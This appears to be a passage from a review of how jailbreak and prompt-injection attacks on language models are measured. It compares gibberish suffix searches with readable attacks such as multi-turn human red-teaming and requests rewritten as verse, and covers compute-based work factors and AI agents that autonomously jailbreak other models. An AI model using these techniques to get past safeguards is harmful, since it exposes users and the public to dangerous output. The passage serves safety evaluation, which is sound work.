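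GCG may be weak here because it chooses which tokens to swap using gradients, which are of little use on text. A gradient estimates how a tiny change in the input would affect the output, but an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Hofer and colleagues tried a version that proposed swaps at random, and on two of the four groups of tasks it did at least as well, with a success rate of about 33% against 25% for the standard version.

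### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues point out that experts working by trial and error have routinely done better than programs at breaking language models' defences. Researchers expected the opposite, perhaps because simple programs had broken image classifiers' defences far more reliably than any person could.

In an early demonstration, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with four different defences, using 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people tried each request, and each had up to 30 minutes to converse with the model. The researchers also ran six single-message attack programs on the three openly available defences.

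| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, over several messages | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| PAIR (readable) | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| GCG (gibberish) | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% |
| At least one of the six programs | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |

RR, LAT and DERTA are three ways of training a model to resist jailbreaks. The difference in success rate between PAIR and GCG is small and reverses on DERTA. Human red-teamers succeed far more often than either program. If readability were the main reason for their success, PAIR, which also writes readable prompts, should have come much closer to them.

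Back-and-forth conversation is a more likely reason. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message, and a common tactic was to ask a series of questions that each seemed harmless. The human attacks also weren't all readable in the ordinary sense. In one, the red-teamer wrote the request in unusual characters that resemble normal letters.

Li and colleagues warn against treating the table as a direct comparison. People could send several messages and the programs only one, people cost far more, and 30 minutes of a person's time is not equivalent to a fixed number of search steps. But the judging was stricter for people, whose attacks counted only if the red-teamer, a reviewer and a language model all accepted them.

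On DERTA, no single program unlocked more than 35.0% of the requests, but the six together unlocked 68.3% (last row of the table), so they must have succeeded on quite different requests. A test that left out the gibberish attacks, or the readable ones, could miss requests that only those attacks would unlock.

The fourth defence, a closed model called Cygnet, shows the same problem for rankings. Its developers had reported a success rate of 0% for the automated attacks, which made it look safer than RR. The red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests to Cygnet and 51.7% of those to RR.

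### A closer contest

Nasr and colleagues had both people and a program attack 29 scenarios, each combining a model, a defence and a prompt-injection task. The program used a language model to rewrite earlier attempts in response to feedback. It succeeded in 69% of the scenarios with up to 800 queries each, while at least one person succeeded in each scenario.

The second figure pools the efforts of everyone who tried, often hundreds of people, while the program had only one run per scenario. The program did better than two of the three individuals who attempted all 29 scenarios, and slightly worse than the third, who succeeded on 75%.

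The program's attacks were mostly readable too, so this comparison is between human and automated attackers rather than between readable and gibberish text. But the competition does show that people didn't need long or elaborate inputs. Participants beat every challenge despite an incentive to be brief. Each success earned 5,000 points minus one point per token, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200.

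The study tested only one of its 12 defences against both a gibberish search and a readable attack. That defence, RPO, adds a protective string to the prompt. The gibberish search, GCG, succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests, and a language model that Nasr and colleagues had trained to write readable attacks succeeded on 98%, so the form of the attack made almost no difference against a defence this weak.

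### Requests rewritten as verse

Readable attacks don't always need an expert or a long search. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as poems and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine developers. The 20 poems they wrote by hand, in English and Italian, got harmful answers 62% of the time.

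They also had a language model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, with five of their own poems as style examples. This is the better test because each poem can be compared with its prose original. The prose requests succeeded 8.08% of the time and the poems 43.07%. No one revised a poem after seeing how a model had responded.

Success rates varied widely between models, so the technique is not universal in the sense of working on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to all 20 hand-written poems, GPT-5 to two and GPT-5 nano to none. Converting requests into verse raised the success rate from 9.90% to 72.04% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 2.11% to 5.24% for Anthropic's. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the rate from 2.27% to 0.60%.

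Three language models judged the answers, and people checked a sample of 600. An answer counted as unsafe if it willingly engaged with a harmful request, even if it gave no actual instructions, so some successes may have been of little use to an attacker. Bisconti and colleagues believe their rates are probably too low because they judged conservatively. But they also note that language models used as judges tend to report too much harm, which would make the rates too high.

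The study of requests written as poems didn't test gibberish, so it doesn't show which kind of attack works better. It does show that a very simple change can have a large effect. The rule "put the request into verse" is short, and anyone can follow it or ask a chatbot to. A poem may still have a higher perplexity than prose, because its words are less predictable. A measure of simplicity might therefore treat this attack as a serious weakness, while a strict perplexity limit might exclude some of the poems.

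### Do readable attacks transfer better between models?

An attacker can't run GCG directly on a closed model, so a string found on an open model has to transfer to the closed one. A readable attack might transfer better because it relies on meaning, and all language models learn meaning from similar text.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) offers this explanation for an experiment with older models. Prompts that PAIR found on Vicuna worked on other models more often than GCG strings found on Vicuna did, except on GPT-3.5. PAIR's prompts also lost less of their effect than the GCG strings when the target had either of two added defences.

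Other evidence is less clear. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) rates hand-written jailbreaks as low in transferability, and both token searches and automatically reworded prompts as moderate. Results for GCG alone also vary widely. In *Beyond Suffixes* (2026), suffixes from a single source model succeeded between 0% and 61% of the time, depending on the target.

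In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that whether a jailbreak transfers from a source model to a target model depends on how strongly it works on the source and how similarly the two models represent text internally. Their explanation does not involve readability. They also increased transfer by training the source model on the target's answers to harmless questions, which made the two models more alike. An attacker could do the same with a closed model, so a low transfer rate today may not be a lasting obstacle.

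If they are right, readability could still help indirectly, since two models may represent a sentence more similarly than a string of noise. But Boreiko and colleagues found that making gibberish attacks pass a stricter perplexity limit had little effect on transfer to most targets. They generated PRS and GCG strings on Llama 2 7B and tried them on three GPT models and three large open models. Success rates mostly stayed high at every limit, even where the strings did poorly on Llama 2 itself.

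The target's safety training seemed to matter more. Attacks transferred least to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They transferred better to Hermes 3, which another developer had made from the same base model without concern for safety.

Gibberish can also transfer from one request to another. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes a test of 15 GCG suffixes, each made for one request to one of five older open models and then reused on other requests. On the new requests, suffixes from searches that went badly by GCG's own measure worked 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those from searches that went well. A long search may fit a suffix so closely to one request that it works less well on others.

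Some of the older models answer harmful requests without any attack, which may explain part of this success. Still, the result suggests that someone with no technical skill could reuse a suffix for a new purpose.

### Does gibberish still work on newer models?

Hofer and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer to stronger models. They took GCG strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and inserted them, unchanged, into the same tasks for seven other models. On Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, strings made for a single task succeeded in 24.7% of trials, compared with 61.3% on the original model. The success rate of universal strings fell less, from 47.5% to 36.0%.

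The attacks rarely succeeded outside the Qwen family. Their success rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest rate was 7.7%, for universal strings on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 2023, Zou and colleagues' suffixes had reached 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though for jailbreaks rather than prompt injections.

TAP did slightly better against GPT-5, with a success rate of 4.5% to 4.7%. The comparison also favours TAP, the readable attack, because it could query GPT-5 and adjust to its responses, while the GCG strings came from a much smaller model and were fixed. A fair test would require running GCG on GPT-5 itself, and only OpenAI has the access to do that.

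When attackers have access to a model's internals, gibberish attacks are still getting stronger. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, designed new search programs in the style of GCG. They started from more than 30 existing methods and repeatedly changed, combined and tested them without human help.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that decides whether a message breaks a safety policy. The researchers appended 30-token suffixes to 40 requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The best existing method got the model to label 48% of these messages safe, and the best new one reached 80%. For a jailbreak to succeed, the model behind this filter would also have to answer the request.

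The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best new method made it print the word "Hacked" in all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded 82% of the time. Printing one word is a much easier goal than giving detailed weapon instructions. But the agents had developed the method on smaller, unrelated models, so they had found a better way to search for attacks, not just a quirk of this model.

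Gibberish attacks may succeed less often on some models because developers have trained those models against them. Boreiko and colleagues noticed that successful PRS attacks on Llama 3.1 used word pairs that were more common than those in successful attacks on Llama 2, even without a perplexity limit. They took this as a hint that Meta had included gibberish in Llama 3.1's safety training. If so, GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 is low because researchers focused on gibberish attacks. It would be a mistake to stop testing for gibberish because the rate is now low, since developers might then stop training against it.

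### How the same evidence produces opposite headlines

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searches over tokens significantly outperform attacks written by language models. Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work with ordinary text. Each conclusion is fair to its own experiments, but the studies above differ in nearly everything that affects a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing numbers from studies that differ in this way.

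The choice of attack can matter more than the defence. Against RR, a defence that uses a method called circuit breakers, GCG succeeded 2.9% of the time, PAIR 5.4%, and human red-teamers 51.7% on the same requests. When Nasr and colleagues trained a language model specifically to attack circuit breakers, it succeeded on 100% of their HarmBench requests. That figure comes from a separate experiment with its own scoring, but this can hardly explain a range from 3% to 100%. Readable attacks therefore look far stronger than GCG if they are represented by the red-teamers, but barely stronger if they are represented by PAIR.

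Success rates also depend on the attack budget and on how attempts are counted, and a company could honestly report a low or a high rate from the same results. Hofer and colleagues made four universal TAP attacks on GPT-5 and tried each one six times per task. Of all the trials, 4.7% succeeded, but at least one of the four attacks worked on 30.0% of the tasks. The difference was even larger in the human competition. Participants eventually beat every challenge, but fewer than 1% of their submissions succeeded against GPT-5 mini with a defence called Spotlighting.

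Automatic judges also make errors. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand and compared their labels with the verdicts of six automatic judges. The judge they used for their benchmark missed 18% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. The original version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 52% and wrongly flagged 8%. A Llama 3 model using instructions written by Boreiko and colleagues missed 6% but wrongly flagged 10%.

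Suppose an attack's true success rate is 50%. With these error rates, its measured success rate would be 0.5 × 48% + 0.5 × 8% = 28% using Llama Guard and 0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 10% = 52% using the Llama 3 judge. If one study tested gibberish attacks with the Llama 3 judge and another tested readable attacks with Llama Guard, gibberish would appear almost twice as effective even if both kinds of attack succeeded half the time.

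False alarms, where the judge counts a failed attack as a success, matter most for weak attacks. With the benchmark's own judge, an attack that never worked could still score about 4%. PAIR scored between 2% and 4% on five of the six Llama models, which is hard to tell from zero. The gap between PRS and the readable programs is much too wide for such errors to explain, but the order of the readable programs on those models is weak evidence of which works better.

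## Is the effort of an attack a better weight than its form?

Since success rates depend so much on how long an attacker keeps trying, we could measure that effort directly and ignore the wording. Cryptographers already rate ciphers this way, by their *work factor*, which is the amount of computing an attacker needs to break them. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so someone who tries them one at a time needs about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average. Nobody can do that, so the cipher counts as secure even though breaking it is possible in principle. If a cryptographer finds a shortcut, the work factor drops to the amount of computing the shortcut takes, because attackers will use the easiest method they know.

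Ehghaghi and colleagues want to test language models in the same way. They think it is enough for developers to make jailbreaks take more effort than realistic attackers would spend, even if jailbreaks remain possible. On this view, whether an attack is a polite sentence or a string of noise matters only if it affects the effort required.

### Measuring effort in computation

Their unit is the floating-point operation, the basic arithmetic step of a neural network. A model with N parameters needs about 2 × N × L operations to process L tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a 250-token answer takes about 2 × 8 billion × 250 = 4 trillion operations, or 4 teraFLOPs. This count is the same on any computer, and it can be used to compare very different attacks.

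Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three attacks on 200 HarmBench requests. The one that uses the least compute puts the request into one of eight templates, chosen at random for each attempt. Several templates set up a role-play and two encode text in Base64, so the set includes both readable and unreadable inputs. PAIR uses more compute because a second language model rewrites the request after each failure. GCG uses the most. In each round, it tries 128 candidate suffixes on the target and calculates gradients, which takes about 210 teraFLOPs for an 8-billion-parameter model, about as much as generating 50 answers.

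A *risk-compute curve* plots an attack's success against its cost. For each limit λ on the number of steps, R(λ) is the share of requests that the attack unlocks within λ steps. C(λ) is the average computation it spends per request, given that it stops as soon as it succeeds. *Compute to 50% risk* is then

C₅₀ = min { C(λ) : R(λ) ≥ 0.5 }

or the average cost per request at the smallest limit that lets the attack unlock at least half of the requests. A higher value is better for the defender. If the attack doesn't unlock half of them within ten steps, the longest limit in the study, the value is infinite.

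| Target model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before assistant training | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on preferences | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 504 | 72 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31 | 21 |
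| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189 | 45 | 25 |

The values are in teraFLOPs. Against the final version of Tulu 3, GCG takes about 20 times as much compute as templates. An attacker who can choose between them will start with templates, so by the cryptographer's standard the model's work factor is 26 rather than GCG's 504.

The same reasoning applies to model size. Between the smallest and the largest Qwen2.5 model, the compute needed to reach 50% rises 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates, so size offers little protection against someone who picks the attack that needs less compute. Most of the 20-fold rise comes from running a bigger model. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, and GCG runs it more than a hundred times per round, so extra resistance accounts for a factor of only about 1.3.

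The template figures have a different problem. They include the compute used by the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks every answer. Generating ten answers with the smallest Qwen2.5 model takes at most about 3 teraFLOPs, so judging must account for most of the 8 teraFLOPs in the table. A real attacker can read the answers instead. Without the judge, the compute needed for templates would probably rise more steeply with model size.

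The reported compute totals are also lower than the paper's formula implies. The judge processes about 2,000 tokens each time, which alone should take 32 teraFLOPs, yet the reported total for templates on the final Tulu 3 is 26 teraFLOPs. GCG would still take the most compute after a correction, but the exact ratios might change.

None of these amounts of compute would deter anyone. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed at most 10 hours on one graphics card to run GCG on 200 requests, or three minutes per request. A total of 504 teraFLOPs is about 2⁴⁹ operations, far fewer than the 2¹²⁷ guesses needed on average to find a 128-bit key. The curves are useful for comparing models, but they don't show that any of these models is cryptographically secure.

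Effort measurements do show differences that a single success rate can hide. Tulu 3 was hardest to jailbreak after the first stage of assistant training, and the later stages made it easier to attack. After extra safety training, Qwen3 4B took somewhat more effort to attack with PAIR and templates, but much less with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the extra training used adversarial prompts in natural language. A score that ignored gibberish would record only the improvement. A work factor based on the attack that takes the least effort would also record only an improvement, from 21 to 25, so measuring effort doesn't guarantee that a weakness to gibberish will show up.

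An average over all requests can also mislead, because an attacker may need much less effort for the kind of request they care about. With templates, reaching 50% on the safety-trained Qwen3 model took about five times as much effort for harassment as for cybercrime.

### Why long searches win other benchmarks

In the benchmark by Boreiko and colleagues, GCG had a higher success rate than PAIR. But on the final Tulu 3, the success rates after ten steps were 54% for GCG, 79% for PAIR and 90% for templates.

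The main reason is probably the ten-step limit. Each step of PAIR or the template attack is a complete new attempt, so ten steps give either a reasonable chance. GCG's search normally takes hundreds of steps, so it may achieve little in the first ten and still overtake other attacks later, while a program with eight templates soon runs out of new things to try.

The targets and judges also differed, but the two results are compatible. Simple attacks succeed on many requests with little effort, and long searches can succeed on some of the rest.

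A sensible attacker would try the templates first and save the search for requests where the templates fail. The shortened search takes three minutes per request. A full GCG search makes about 200 times as many queries, so it would take about ten hours on the same graphics card. That is too long for someone who is only curious, but not for someone who badly wants one particular answer. The effort needed to deter an attacker therefore depends on how valuable the answer is. Ehghaghi and colleagues name this as a gap in their method, since it counts all successes equally.

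### Hours to a universal jailbreak

Computation is a poor measure of the effort behind attacks that people invent, so testers usually report working time instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with companies to test their safeguards by trying to break them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on the first and more than 7 hours on the second, a roughly 40-fold increase.

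AISI attributes this progress mainly to the companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were hardly more robust. But AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The two times also measure different kinds of work. On the first system, the expert found and applied a publicly known attack, while on the second, the expert had to develop a new one. The ten minutes therefore exclude the time the original inventor spent developing the attack, which nobody recorded.

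The times also depend heavily on what the attacker wants. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about AISI's work, Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the times for the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says AISI is working on better ones.

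In January 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak in its defence after more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, which CNAS describes as a first for the company. They did find jailbreaks that worked on only some requests. The 1,700 hours can't be compared directly with AISI's 7, because AISI's figure is the time until a success, while Anthropic's is the total time all the testers spent without one. If successes came at random at a constant rate, 1,700 hours without any would still be compatible with an average of one every 570 hours or so. That figure is only illustrative, because real attackers learn from their failures.

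In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Two months later, its experts needed six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, according to OpenAI's system card for the model. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented AISI from checking the final version.

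CNAS treats the six hours as a sign that jailbreaks had become easier to find. But OpenAI's account doesn't say whether AISI used the automated method, and the test concerned cybersecurity, where earlier safeguards had been weaker than in biology. Comparing six hours in one field with seven in another doesn't show whether safeguards got better or worse. If the attackers' tools improved, the time would have fallen even for an unchanged model. This is true of any work factor, including in cryptography, so old times need remeasuring before anyone compares them with new ones.

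The effort an attack takes also depends on the attacker's access. In tests of the next model, GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. According to OpenAI, the testers could see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the safety policy and live feedback from the classifiers. An outsider has none of this and would probably take longer.

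### People's time and computers' time

OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on standard graphics processors, the equivalent of running one for 80 years. It tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack did not make the model noticeably less able. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed 10.0% of the tasks at first and 0% after further changes.

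80 years of machine time produced an attack that worked one time in ten, while people with inside information needed only hours to find universal attacks. Machine time and human time can't be converted into each other at a fixed rate. Measuring effort in teraFLOPs will underrate attacks that depend on human insight, and measuring it in hours of human work will underrate attacks that someone can leave running overnight.

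Totals for different models are also hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, gives 200,000 processor hours for one measured part of its automated testing. That figure leaves out the rest of the testing and all the computing by the attacking models, so the apparent drop in effort from GPT-5.6 may not be real. OpenAI also says that its newer attack programs achieve more with the same computing. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met the criteria for a serious jailbreak, though OpenAI's own searches found some that produced help with exploits, which it then worked to block. The card doesn't give the number of hours the four companies spent, so their result can't be put on the same scale as AISI's.

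OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any such model, and its aim is for attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover them. It worries less about jailbreaks that work for a single task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the effort required grows exponentially.

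That is true only if a failure sends the attacker back to the start. If each exchange gets through 90% of the time, the chance of getting through 100 in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But if the attacker can retry a blocked exchange, the task takes about 111 attempts instead of 100. How fast effort grows therefore depends on what happens after a failure, such as whether the company suspends the account.

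### Counting attempts

The number of tries is a third unit of effort, and the easiest to record. OpenAI reports some of its results for Astra this way, as the chance that the model withstands all of n attacks.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, studied how success grows when an attacker sends the same prompt again and again. If each answer to a prompt is safe with probability p, the chance that k independent answers are all safe is pᵏ. Averaging over many prompts gives the share of them that still hold after k tries. They found two patterns:

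- without an attack string, the share falls roughly as C × k^(−ν)
- with a strong one, it falls roughly as C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

C, ν and μ are constants that depend on the model and the attack. In the first case, some prompts have almost no chance of an unsafe answer, so each further try helps less. If ν is 0.5, halving the share of prompts that have not yet produced an unsafe answer takes four times as many tries. In the second case, the added string gives even the safest prompts a real chance of an unsafe answer. If μ is 0.1, every seven further tries at least halve that share.

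They tested strings from both GCG and AutoDAN, so the faster pattern isn't limited to gibberish. Llama 3.2 3B showed it, but a stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the slower pattern even under attack. For weak models, then, finding a good string makes every later try more effective, and a score based only on the number of tries would miss the effort of finding it.

### Once found, an attack can be copied

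Effort has a weakness as a weight for jailbreaks that it mostly lacks in cryptography. Different people use different keys, so an attacker who breaks one has to start again on the next. Everyone who uses a chatbot talks to the same model, and a universal jailbreak that works for one person will usually work for all of them. If finding it takes F hours, using it takes u hours, and n people use it, the cost per person is

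F/n + u

If an expert spends seven hours finding an attack and 10,000 people use it, the effort averages two and a half seconds per user, plus the time to paste it. A weight based on the seven hours reflects only the inventor's effort, while a weight based on pasting would be the same for nearly all published attacks.

The best argument for weighting by form is that publishing an attack doesn't change its wording. The expert needed only 10 minutes to jailbreak AISI's first system because someone else had published the method, and it might have taken hours a few months earlier. A score based on perplexity would have been the same on both dates, which makes it easier to compare models over time.

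Readable attacks may also be easier to spread and to adapt after a developer blocks them. Anyone can explain "put the request into verse" in conversation, and a person who understands the idea can reword a blocked prompt, while someone who has only copied a nonsense string has to wait for a new one. CNAS distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a finished prompt. The difference is often small for a readable attack but large for a GCG suffix, because someone who reads a paper about GCG still has to run the search.

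But stability is an advantage only for comparing models. Publishing a jailbreak increases the risk, and a measure that stays the same doesn't reflect that increase. It is also uncertain whether readable attacks survive repairs better. When OpenAI tried systematic variations of known attacks on Astra, none produced a working exploit on its benchmark.

The formula also suggests that a better effort score would need to include how many people will use an attack before the developer blocks it. Neither the hours spent finding an attack nor its wording measures this. An attack that takes a lot of work to find threatens only a few targets if it stays secret, and may still do little harm after someone posts it online if the developer blocks it within a day.

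### Searching on one model to attack another

An attacker can also save effort by searching on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this by trying GCG suffixes found on a small open model against Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model. The paper names the small model inconsistently, but in the results it is Qwen2.5 0.5B, one sixteenth the size of the target. The suffixes worked on 15% of the requests. Success rose quickly at first, then levelled off well below 50%.

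By their measure, the target's cost to 50% risk is infinite, yet the attacker has succeeded on roughly one request in seven with a small fraction of the effort of a direct search. A single threshold can hide this kind of partial success. More awkwardly, a model's work factor now depends on what other models exist. If a company releases an open model that resembles a rival's closed one, the closed model may become easier to attack even though it hasn't changed. Angell and colleagues found that attackers can make a source model more like the target, which also suggests that the target's work factor depends on other models.

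A defender of weighting by form can answer that gibberish does worst at transferring to other models. The strings that Hofer and colleagues found on a small open model almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker without access to a strong model's internals is therefore better off using sentences, and a score that discounts gibberish roughly reflects that. This argument is fair for closed models today, but it fails for open ones, where attackers can search on the target itself. The low transfer rates may also rise if search programs or source models improve.

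Open models raise a more basic problem for any score based on wording. AISI notes that people who have a model's weights can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off extra filters. They then need no jailbreak, so there is no input to score. A measure of effort still works, because it can count an hour of retraining just as it counts an hour of writing prompts. According to a summary of Davies's talk, AISI found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, a difference that measures of form can't capture.

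### Language models that run the attack

AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop a universal jailbreak. But the novice may be able to have another model do the work. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested this with four reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Each attacker received one set of instructions and a harmful goal, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models without further help. The conversations began with a greeting and usually moved step by step towards the goal. The 70 goals covered subjects such as cybercrime, poison and weapons.

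Three language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The researchers counted only a 5 as a success, a score meant for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. They report an overall attack success rate of 97.14%, which means that for 68 of the 70 goals, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target got a 5 at some point. This rate is not the chance that a single conversation works. The attackers did best on cybercrime goals, where 7.89% of all answers got a 5.

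Results depended heavily on the attacker. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the goals, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.86%, partly because it repeatedly included its plans in its messages to the target. The targets differed even more. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the goals and GPT-4o to 61.43%, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so for 2.86% (two of 70) against all four attackers together.

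When the researchers sent the goals directly to the targets as a check, the highest rate of top scores was 4.28%. The conversations clearly helped, but this comparison overstates their effect because each target received one direct message per goal and up to 40 messages from the attackers. The study involved no unskilled users, so its claim that non-experts could do the same is an inference from the set-up. The claim is plausible because the only manual step is to paste in the instructions.

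If the claim is right, a weight based on hours of expert work will soon be out of date. A conversation that would once have taken a skilled person half an hour now takes a machine a few minutes. Safeguards on the attacking model can restore some of the effort. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped on ethical grounds after identifying the jailbreak as successful, though by then the harmful answer already existed.

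This development arguably favours weighting by form. The attackers wrote in ordinary language. They used flattery or other attempts to build rapport in about 85% of cases and pretended to have an educational or research purpose in about 69%. As such attacks take less effort, a test that gives full weight to fluent prompts will remain valid, whereas one based on the hours an attack took last year will discount them too much.

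The measure of form matters, though. Attack messages with technical jargon averaged 532 tokens, or about 1,600 bits at an assumed three bits per token. A weight based on total description length would be almost zero for such a message, however low its perplexity. Automation is also reducing the effort of finding gibberish attacks as well as readable ones, since AI agents in *Claudini* designed better searches for gibberish.

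### Text that only an agent reads

Prompt injections that attackers plant in web pages, emails and files differ from jailbreaks because the person using the AI agent is the victim, not the attacker. One of the usual reasons for caring about natural wording also doesn't apply to them. Nobody has to type the planted text, and possibly only the agent will ever read it, so it doesn't need to look like something a person would write.

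An attacker can also reach many agents with a single planted text. OpenAI reports that Astra failed to resist 0.21% of planted instructions in an automated test, about 18 times lower than its predecessor's 3.77%. But if a million agents read the same text and failed at that rate, about 2,100 would still obey it, and the attacker would have written it only once. A measure of effort per attack therefore has to account for the size of the audience, as it does with copied jailbreaks.

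One reply from supporters of weighting by form is that a perplexity filter can check planted text even if no person does, though such filters work less well for agents that read code, logs or encoded attachments.

The better reply is that planted text often has to work the first time, because the attacker may not know which model will read it and may have no chance to see the response and revise. GCG strings transfer poorly, so for now an attacker who gets one chance at an unknown agent would do better to write a sentence. But the sentence's advantage comes from how well each kind of text works on an unfamiliar model, and testers can measure that directly by trying planted text on agents the attacker has never queried.

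## What do people who get past safeguards actually write?

We need records of real conversations to learn which attacks people use, because tests only show which attacks can work. Two large studies of such records seem to disagree. Burden and colleagues analysed about 40,000 conversations in which people were deliberately trying to get harmful output, and found that harmful conversations tended to be longer and more complex than harmless ones. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, 2025) collected 2.2 million conversations, over 90% of them from general-purpose chatbots, and found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than anything else people write. Manuel Cebrian is an author of both studies.

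### Longer conversations and more harm

The 40,000 conversations come from a red-teaming dataset that Anthropic published. People attacked four versions of a language model: a plain one with no safety training and three with different safeguards. Burden and colleagues compared the fifth of conversations scored most harmful with the fifth scored most harmless.

The harmful conversations had slightly higher medians for both length and complexity, and more of them were very long, but the two groups overlapped heavily. By the paper's counts, 80% of the harmful conversations were with one model, and 78% of the harmless ones were with two others. If people write differently to a model that keeps refusing, the difference in models explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the same pattern appeared within each model.

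Getting past a safeguard may not take a long conversation, even if the conversations that succeed tend to be long. Someone who is getting harmful answers has a reason to keep going, and every extra message gives the model another chance to produce one.

Length and complexity had a correlation of 0.949, largely because complexity is a sum over tokens. Length alone accounts for about 90% of the variation in complexity, so counting characters would rank these conversations in nearly the same order as scoring them with a language model. The two measures would rank ciphers and gibberish differently, but the high correlation suggests that red-teamers seldom used either. To find out whether harmful conversations were stranger, and not just longer, we would have to divide complexity by length.

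Burden and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether a conversation was harmful from its length and complexity alone.

| Model | Harmful | Harmless | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no safety training | 1,401 | 361 | 0.818 | 0.108 | 0.163 |
| Context distillation | 6,211 | 1,385 | 0.737 | 0.115 | 0.149 |
| Trained with human feedback | 158 | 3,580 | 0.622 | 0.044 | 0.041 |
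| Rejection sampling | 22 | 2,467 | 0.455 | 0.010 | 0.009 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a random harmful conversation than to a random harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The last column is the Brier score for always predicting the overall share of harmful conversations.

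The program ranks 82% of such pairs correctly for the plain model but only 62% for the model trained with human feedback, where its probabilities are also slightly worse than the constant guess. The AUROC below 0.5 for rejection sampling is based on only 22 harmful conversations, so it means little. Length and complexity therefore predict harm best for the model without safety training, which has no trained refusals to get past.

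The program used length and complexity together, so these figures don't show what complexity adds beyond length. It probably adds little, since the two measures have a correlation of 0.949.

### A dozen measures and hardly any difference

Creo and colleagues combined six public collections of chatbot conversations. The two largest, LMSYS and WildChat, record people using general chatbots. Others come from red-teaming events at the hacker convention DEF CON and from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their wildest conversations. The researchers sorted the conversations into successful jailbreaks, failed jailbreaks and normal conversations, then drew a sample of 103,981 that overrepresented the rarer types. They measured the users' messages in 12 ways, including length, compressibility, variety of vocabulary, readability and predictability to a small language model.

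With more than 250,000 user messages, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Creo and colleagues therefore relied on a measure of how large each difference was, called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

X and Y are the scores of two random messages, one from each group. δ is 0 if neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 if every message in one group scores higher than every message in the other.

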